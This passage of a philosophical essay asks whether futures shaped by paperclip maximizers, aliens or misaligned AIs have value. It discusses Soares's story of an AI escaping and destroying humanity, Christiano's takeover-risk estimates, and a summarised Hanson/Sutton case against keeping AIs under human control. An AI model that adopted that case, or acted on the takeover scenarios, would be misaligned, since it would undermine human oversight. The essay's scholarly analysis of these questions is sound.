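If he is right about what the word means, value can't lie entirely beyond what we would endorse on reflection. To know that paperclips are worthless, we only need to know about paperclips and our own standards. A realist will reply that this changes the subject, since she wanted to know whether our standards are the right ones.

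### Norms of far more powerful beings

Perhaps other beings are better than we are at discovering what is good. In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be civilisations that span galaxies, people simulating our world, superintelligent machines or gods. They may share norms, either because advanced minds come to want similar things or because they have found ways to cooperate.

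Bostrom thinks we would have several reasons to respect such norms. Powerful beings may be able to help or harm us. We might owe them consideration, just as you might leave a sleeping compartment's window open because the other passengers asked, even if you were strong enough to close it. Morality might partly consist of their norms, or of an idealised version of them. Or, if morality is independent of what anyone wants, these beings may know more about it than we do. Bostrom sees no reason why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be especially good at finding moral truths. He recommends humility rather than picking the voting system we find fairest, whether that means one vote per person or one per joule of energy, and insisting that the rest of the cosmos adopt it.

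Bostrom mentions the possibility that when civilisations fail to give their AIs the goals they intended, nearly all of the failures go in the same direction. A host made up of these AIs would then share a single goal. If that goal were paperclips, we might make some to avoid trouble or out of courtesy, but neither reason would make paperclips good in themselves.

If the host's norms were part of morality, its wishes would bear on the value of paperclips. But Bostrom allows that these norms might reflect preferences weighted by resources or power. If such norms determined what is good, a large enough army of maximizers could make paperclips good by winning a war. An idealised version of the norms might avoid this, but its proponents would have to say what makes it ideal, and idealising ourselves raised the same difficulty.

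The opinion of a host of maximizers could also be evidence about value. Suppose that each of ten judges is twice as likely to call a thing good if it is good as if it is not, and that they reach their opinions independently. If all ten call it good, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them copied the first, the odds only double. If their opinions have no connection with the truth, the odds stay the same, however many judges there are. The maximizers would probably be like this last group, since a common fault in how AIs are built would fully explain why they all want paperclips.

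More respectable hosts face a similar problem. Some process gave them their values too, and a realist would have to explain why that process was more reliable than ours. Pointing to their superior science isn't enough because, under Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, great intelligence can go with almost any goal.

A 2026 LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper orders the paper's assumptions so that each depends on the ones before it. The first is that rationality is a useful way to think about such beings. The next are that they can coordinate, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos, that some of these preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to comply, and that a superintelligence could discover them. The discussion also distinguishes norms, which persist because many parties expect one another to follow them, from domination, which needs only one party strong enough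 to impose a rule easily. If the members of the host were very unequal in power, our reasons for obeying them might be mostly prudential. Many advanced civilisations might also stay out of the host because they did not want to influence anyone, so its members might not be typical even of advanced minds.

Whether the host's norms were evidence about value or only about power would depend on why its members had them. Rules against theft and broken promises help almost any group whose members deal with one another, so even if every civilisation had them, this might show only that they are useful. A norm that heavily burdened its followers and gave them nothing in return might be better evidence about value. If a thousand civilisations with separate histories all protected a certain kind of lifeless crystal, and none of them gained by it, we should wonder whether they had noticed something we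 had missed. We currently know of no such norm and no such civilisations.

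## Futures made by minds unlike ours

Real agents get their goals from a history such as evolution or training rather than at random, as Arbital acknowledges. So even if nearly all random goals lead to something like paperclips, the goals of real aliens and AIs may lead to something better. They may also lead to something worse, because a process that produces minds a little like ours could produce minds that enjoy cruelty.

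Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2023 that he would welcome a future full of alien or artificial minds enjoying themselves in ways he could barely understand, but he doesn't expect AIs to create one. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks the wish for other beings to get what they want is a human one that other minds need not share.

He illustrates this with a story about first contact. Humans who have spread happily through space meet the horde of an Ant Queen. Her drones explain that they would like to kill the humans and take their resources, but will trade because the humans are too well defended. The humans can't believe that a sentient creature would have no regard for others. The drones reply that this idea is a human one. We could be fond of the Ant Queen and wish her well without her becoming fond of us.

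### Variety with nobody watching

His second story is closer to the question about paperclips. An engineer doubts that the AI she is training will be obsessed with one thing. Her colleague asks whether humans would look obsessed to a squiggle maximizer, since we would fill every galaxy with civilisations and never spare one for squiggles. She still can't believe that the AI's values will be simple. Then the AI escapes, burns the Earth for fuel, wipes out young alien species, and turns the stars into puppet shows in which vaguely human figures act out whatever its training taught it to want. No two shows are alike, but nobody is left to watch them because the AI has taken itself apart to build the machinery.

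A hedonist can place great value on a galaxy of hedonium, even though it would be as monotonous as a galaxy could be. The puppet shows, by contrast, are complicated and endlessly varied but seem to be worth nothing. If that is right, we can't defend a future merely by predicting that it will be complex.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, disagreed with Soares at length in the comments. Most of their exchange is about whether an AI that took over would spare existing humans. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thinks it unreasonable to be nearly certain that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on us. Soares replies that most ways of "satisfying" a weaker creature's preferences would leave us dead or unrecognisable.

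Whether an AI spares us is a surprisingly poor guide to how good the future would be. About 10²² stars are within reach, and a trillionth of them, ten billion stars, would be ample for everyone now alive. An AI could set these aside and make paperclips from the rest. On a theory where value grows with the resources used, that future would still have lost almost everything. An AI could also kill us all and then build something wonderful. The killing would be a terrible crime, but anyone judging the whole future would still have to count what came after it.

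### Whether the example needs a sterile future

The comment that bears on paperclips comes later in the thread. Christiano had said that Soares didn't understand opponents such as the economist Robin Hanson and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. When Soares asked how he would put their view, Christiano wrote a short version. He offered it as a fairer summary of their position, though people sometimes treat it as his own.

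On this view, humans and AIs will probably want different things, and it would be better for humans if human wants prevailed. But we shouldn't make enormous sacrifices to ensure that, or keep AIs as slaves forever. We wouldn't want such treatment if our situations were reversed, and we have benefited from our own ancestors' tolerance, willing or not, of changes in values. Imagining a universe of paperclips weakens our sympathy for the AI, but according to the summary, this is only because we unrealistically assume that what AIs make will be sterile and dull. The example loses its force if "paperclip" stands instead for something bizarre that neither pleases nor disgusts humans, and that comes from the same stock of diverse, arbitrary desires that any selection process might produce.

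Soares answered that he had written the puppet-show story for exactly this case. Christiano thought the story was persuasive for two other reasons, namely that the AI's values still sound silly and simple and that it kills everyone on the way.

We can test whether the silliness and the murder matter by removing both. Suppose the AI has thousands of intricate desires, arrives in a galaxy that was always lifeless, and builds something as elaborate as any human city, but nobody there feels anything. A hedonist will still rate the galaxy at zero, and most items on Frankena's list of goods will still be missing. So I think Soares is right that neither silliness nor murder is essential to the verdict. But the verdict depends mostly on his stipulation that there is no audience. If the story included beings who enjoyed the shows, the verdict would change, however odd the shows were.

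The two men could therefore agree about every galaxy, given a full description of it, and still disagree about which galaxies AIs are likely to make. To settle that, we would want to know at least how many separate desires training leaves in a system, whether these survive when the system becomes much more powerful and thinks about what it wants, and whether the system is conscious. Researchers could train many systems by different methods, give them spare resources and watch what they do. The summary would look more plausible if all of them went on exploring and making new things long after this had stopped being useful, and Soares's prediction would look more plausible if each settled on a few patterns that take few resources to make.

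The obvious weakness of such tests is that an AI's apparent love of novelty may be imitation, which it could drop once it had no reason to keep it up. As Christiano notes, developers train AIs to imitate humans closely, and people expect the systems to seem kind. The tests also wouldn't show whether the system has experiences.

### What a mixture of desires would change

The summary depends heavily on the word "diverse", and a small calculation shows how much diversity can do. Compare an AI with one desire to an AI with a thousand, which divides its resources equally among them. Suppose each desire has one chance in a thousand of being for something good, independently of the others. The single-minded AI then has a 0.1 per cent chance of making anything good. For the other AI the chance is

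1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So the second AI is far less likely to leave a galaxy with nothing good in it, but the expected share of resources that goes to good things is a thousandth with either AI. We therefore have a strong reason to prefer the second AI if we think value has a low ceiling, but no reason to prefer either if we think value grows in proportion to resources.

The result also depends on the desires being independent. If all thousand came from one quirk in training, they might be all good or all bad, and the AI with many desires would be no safer than the AI with one.

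A participant in the thread argued that if a messy mind might care about the weak by accident, it might equally enjoy watching its enemies suffer or having power over others. A thousand independent desires give many chances for something terrible as well as for something good. Christiano accepted that an AI could care about us in ways that conflict with what we want, and said he was arguing only against the idea that it wouldn't care at all.

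### Selection as a source of goals

Christiano's kindness argument is useful here, even though we have set aside the question of who gets spared, because kindness to strangers arose in humans as a by-product of selection. If selection easily produces such traits, many minds may have goals that a generous judge would respect.

Yudkowsky thinks it took a series of accidents to make humans kind. In Christiano's account of his view, our ancestors had to trade favours but were not intelligent enough to track debts and kinship exactly. They tended to be allied with whoever lived nearby, and they used empathy to predict one another. Religion and a belief in objective morality helped later on. Soares gives a shorter list of causes, namely social life, limited intelligence, and too little time for natural selection to reduce our sympathies. If so much had to happen, we might expect few aliens to be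 kind and almost no AIs.

Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. The factors seem to add up, each contributing a little kindness, and a sum of many independent parts varies less, in proportion to its size, than each part does. If each factor contributes 1 unit of kindness on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a species with only one factor has no kindness if it is one standard deviation below average. With ten factors, the average total is 10 and the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2, so a species with no kindness would be more than three standard deviations below average. Other species will lack some of our ten factors, but they may have others that we lack.

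If the factors multiply, however, one missing factor ruins the product, as in the model of fragile value that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. Nobody in the exchange has evidence showing which picture is right. Still, one reader said the comment had raised to above 5 per cent their estimate of the chance that evolved aliens would be kind, though they remained doubtful about AIs.

This difference arises because evolution shaped us while we were not very clever and has had little time to work on us since, whereas developers keep optimising an AI as it gets smarter. They may therefore remove any kindness that a cleverer system could do without. Christiano considers this the best argument against his view, but thinks it works only if kindness is a handicap in training. Selection can remove only traits that affect performance. A system that would give away a trillionth of its resources will do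 as well in almost any test as one that would give away nothing, so training can't easily favour either.

This applies to many goals besides kindness. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, training won't determine which one the system acquires. That will depend on some other feature of the system. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with our taste for sweet things. Our ancestors did well by eating energy-rich food, and they came to like sweetness. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is very sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone watching the ancestors eat would have found this hard to foresee.

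The comparison is good evidence that we can't infer a mind's eventual goals from the process that shaped it, but weaker evidence that those goals will be worthless. People who like sucralose also like music and friendship, so an alien judge who had predicted a species devoted to calories would be pleasantly surprised by us.

Competition might select goals more directly. One commenter imagines an AI made of many specialised parts that compete and cooperate like firms in an economy, and that eventually adopt the survival of this arrangement as a goal. The commenter thinks that if this is the easiest way to build a powerful mind, something like cosmopolitanism may arise by default. Another commenter suggests training AIs in groups where helping others is rewarded, in the hope that they will come to value it for its own sake, as humans may have done. Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger doubt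 that this would help much. In their view, an AI that developers reward for multiplying among other AIs still ends up killing people, because its architecture differs so much from an animal's and because the developers will get many details of the environment wrong.

### A scale from utopia to the worst possible world

In 2022 Soares and Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven groups and asked how likely each was under different rulers. The table shows this scale and Soares's estimates for humans who somehow never build a superintelligent AI or greatly enhance their own intelligence. I converted his odds to rounded percentages.

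| Future | What it takes to qualify | If humans keep control | Allowing for aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95 per cent of the potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as a universe full of glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as a universe full of typical, fairly happy lives from 2022 | 3% | 21% |
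| Conscious Meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of experience | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range, with little or no experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | about 0 | about 0 |

The forecasts in the last column are so much gloomier because Soares thinks humans without superintelligence would probably lose their part of the universe to somebody else. He gives a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens take it, a 30 per cent chance that an AI the aliens failed to control takes it, and a 20 per cent chance that humans keep it. Only the case where humans keep it leads to the third column.

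If nearly all the runaway AIs belong under Unconscious Meh, as Soares believes, these figures imply that aliens alone have roughly a two in five chance of a Pretty Good future, with most of the remainder in the two groups around zero. He warns that all his numbers are rough and unstable, and the rounding adds to the error, so only the general pattern is worth relying on. He also ranks the rulers from best to worst: humans with an AI that faithfully serves their extrapolated volition, unaided humans, a random alien species, and an AI with the wrong goals. He suspects a large drop at each step.

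Aliens come third because they might share some of what we value. Evolved minds grew from genes that had to pass through a narrow bottleneck, and they probably lived in societies. Selection favoured patterns that last and multiply, and Soares thinks the odd fragments of such a process are more likely to overlap with what we value than those of a process that selects only for intelligence. The overlap is also a risk, because a species that cares about experience can create great joy or great misery, while a squiggle maximizer is indifferent to both. Soares expects sentient sadists to be rare but admits that humans set a bad precedent.

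### How often there would be anybody home

Much of the scale depends on consciousness. Soares puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient at one to two or one to three, so he thinks it more likely that few are. He also sees about a one in four chance that his understanding of the subject contains some huge mistake. He is about 90 per cent sure that if we made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. If he is wrong, he may be wrong about all of them, so his remaining doubt doesn't mean he expects a conscious one every so often.

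To separate intelligence from experience, he imagines a time machine that takes a random series of actions and resets the world unless a chosen outcome has occurred. If that outcome is a world full of paperclips, the machine will look like a brilliant strategist, even though it has no thoughts. Factories will appear, and they will be well defended, because the machine reset the histories without defences.

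He also warns against inferring too much from behaviour. Suppose that what matters morally is silently telling yourself "I sneezed" after a sneeze, and that all your friends report doing this. Then you see a dog sneeze. The dog sneezes for the same ancestral reasons as you, but the silent remark has a different cause, so the sneeze is no evidence that the dog makes the remark. Our sense that a capable animal or machine must have feelings may be the same kind of mistake.

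The time machine example proves that strong optimisation doesn't logically require consciousness, but nobody can build a time machine. Real agents have to learn and plan with limited memory, and experience may come from doing that. The sneeze example is a reason for caution in either direction. Soares says his numbers are based on a partial theory of consciousness that he doesn't set out, so other people have little reason to adopt them.

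More surprisingly, he isn't certain that a future without experience must be worthless. He divides aliens into those who turn galaxies into something valueless and those he calls brethren, who like quite different things from us but in a way we should celebrate. He guesses that the most common type is brethren who have no experiences. They might resemble a race of crystals with a wild culture and a long history, who are fascinating to talk to. He thinks we might, on reflection, prefer sharing the universe with them to having it to ourselves.

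This fits awkwardly with the puppet shows, which seemed worthless because nobody was there to enjoy them. If crystals that feel nothing can be brethren, then a lack of experience isn't enough to make a future worthless. Soares could say that the crystals are somebody, with projects and a past, while the puppets are objects that a vanished AI left running. But an AI civilisation could have projects and a past too. He would then need to rely on his prediction that AIs won't become anything like the crystals, which the view in Christiano's summary contradicts. A strict hedonist avoids the difficulty by giving both futures zero value, apart from the pleasure the crystals' visitors take in the conversation.

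A cosmopolitan can also like the crystals and still care who gets which galaxy. Soares and Bensinger imagine ant-people about to exterminate the gentle Fuzzies, a species too young to defend itself. They think we should care about both species and bargain for the Fuzzies' lives, but should not compromise with the ant-people by caring less about the Fuzzies.

### The case for accepting successors

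In 2018, five years before his exchange with Soares, Christiano distinguished two ways a future run by AIs could be good. The AIs might want what we want, or they might flourish on their own terms and we might be glad for them, as parents can be glad for children whose choices puzzle them. He thought that whether we should be glad depended on what the AIs were like. They could be compared to our companies as easily as to our children, and an automated soft-drinks firm that spread through the universe maximising something like profit would be a much less appealing successor.

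Hanson is more hopeful. As one commenter in the 2023 thread understands him, he expects any descendants of ours who reach the stars to be doing complex and valuable things. He has long stressed that human values would change enormously over centuries even without AI. He asks why we should freeze the values of artificial descendants to keep them like ours if we wouldn't do that to our great-grandchildren.

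A defender of the exclusion argument can partly accept that comparison between AIs and our great-grandchildren, since change in itself may be harmless in both cases. But our great-grandchildren will start with human brains and almost certainly feel pleasure and pain, so their values can drift a long way without much risk of a galaxy without anything of value. We lack that assurance with AIs, so a future they shape could end in paperclips.

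Christiano reports that when he asked Sutton about his position, Sutton agreed that, other things being equal, it would be better to hand the future to uploaded human minds than to powerful AIs. But according to Christiano, Sutton thinks the realistic alternative to a handover to AIs is a society that keeps them as slaves, which he finds morally horrifying. He can therefore admit that a handover loses something and still support it.

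Matthew Barnett argues that we should compare a future run by AIs with the one people would actually create, rather than with a moral ideal. An AI that does what humans want will mostly serve ordinary wants, many of them selfish, and few people plan to spend their wealth making the universe as good as it can be. This correction is fair, but it narrows the gap in value between the two futures only if ordinary consumption produces little value. Billions of people across a galaxy who pursued comfort and friendship for selfish reasons would still enjoy them.

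Most of these are arguments that we may owe an AI something, or that keeping control could require too great a sacrifice. They aren't arguments that every successor's future is as good as ours. The argument from reversed situations is one example. If I were an AI with my own plans, I would want humans to let me pursue them. That may be a reason for humans to be generous, but it doesn't make my plans worth pursuing.

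### Respect for agents whose goals we think worthless

Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, separates these questions more carefully than anyone else in the dispute. He begins by comparing Clippy, a nickname for the paperclip maximizer, with a utilitarian who wants as much hedonium (matter arranged to produce the most pleasure) as possible. Human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms for both goals. With enough power, either agent would have a motive to kill everybody, so preferring something better than paperclips doesn't by itself make us safer for others than Clippy.

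Niceness would make us safer, and Carlsmith takes it to involve giving other agents' preferences some weight in their own right. If an alien doesn't want to die, that is a reason not to kill it, even if you are strong enough to get away with it and think its hobbies are pointless. He doesn't go as far as preference utilitarianism, on which we should satisfy everyone's preferences taken together. He thinks that view fails in cases involving possible people, paperclip maximizers and especially sadists.

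Carlsmith's main example is a group of humans who like paperclips. They are kind, they obey the law, and they spend their spare money on making paperclips, which they stack neatly in their gardens. Most of us would leave them alone, as we would people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference", and liberal societies have spent centuries learning to restrain such wishes. Theories of value do not restrain them in the same way, because these theories are used to rate whole worlds, including what is in everybody's garden.

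Suppose these people are so productive and well organised that they come to own most of everything. They do it honestly and to everyone's benefit, never breaking a promise or harming anybody. People who like other things keep gardens that are vast by our standards, but most of the resources of the future go into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a "catastrophic waste of potential". He says he prefers joy, understanding, beauty and love.

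He also thinks it would be a very different disaster from an invasion. We may use force against someone trying to kill us, but not against a neighbour buying up land for a purpose we find silly. Distant galaxies aren't ours in any ordinary sense, so a dispute over them is more like a race between two countries to settle empty territory. He thinks we should compete in such a race, but without treating the other side as criminals.

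Carlsmith applies the same distinction to a visitor who wakes up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, with no suffering and very little happiness. The visitor likes fun much more than paperclips and could take over. Carlsmith thinks the visitor should mostly leave them alone, and perhaps find another planet. When Yudkowsky wants people to feel tempted to take over an alien world, he describes one full of war or something like factory farming. Carlsmith points out that this adds victims to the case. The fact that we may break into a house to save a child from torture doesn't mean we may break in to improve how the owner spends his evenings.

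A person can accept the exclusion argument, hold that a galaxy of paperclips is worth nothing, and still think it wrong to stop someone from making one. Likewise, showing that we ought to respect an agent gives us no reason to value what it makes more highly. Some of the heat in the dispute between Soares and his critics comes from confusing the question of whether a future has value with the question of whether it would be wrong to stop an agent from making it.

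The hardest part of the view is deciding who qualifies for this respect. Carlsmith is unusually willing to extend it to agents that aren't conscious. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness is sound enough to matter morally as much as people think it does, and he imagines aliens who deny us moral consideration because our way of introspecting lacks some detail that theirs has. But anyone who drops consciousness as the test needs another that excludes things like thermostats. He tentatively suggests some mixture of agency, cognitive sophistication and being the sort of creature one could have cooperated with. A clever paperclip maximizer has plenty of the first two, but whether it has the third depends on whether it would keep an agreement that it was strong enough to break.

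Carlsmith also asks why Yudkowsky's proposal to act on extrapolated volition includes only humans. If we already share the world with AIs that deserve moral concern, excluding them because they aren't human is prejudice. A better reason to exclude them is that their values would make the future worse by our standards, but the people who build the system could use the same reason to exclude most of humanity. Carlsmith would include at least some of these AIs, and admits that the details quickly become difficult.

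Copying AIs can change the outcome of dividing the future equally. Suppose eight billion humans share the world with 792 billion peaceful AIs, most of them copies of a few originals, and everyone gets an equal share of the stars. If the AIs all want paperclips, then even if nobody steals or breaks a promise, 99 per cent of the stars will become paperclips.
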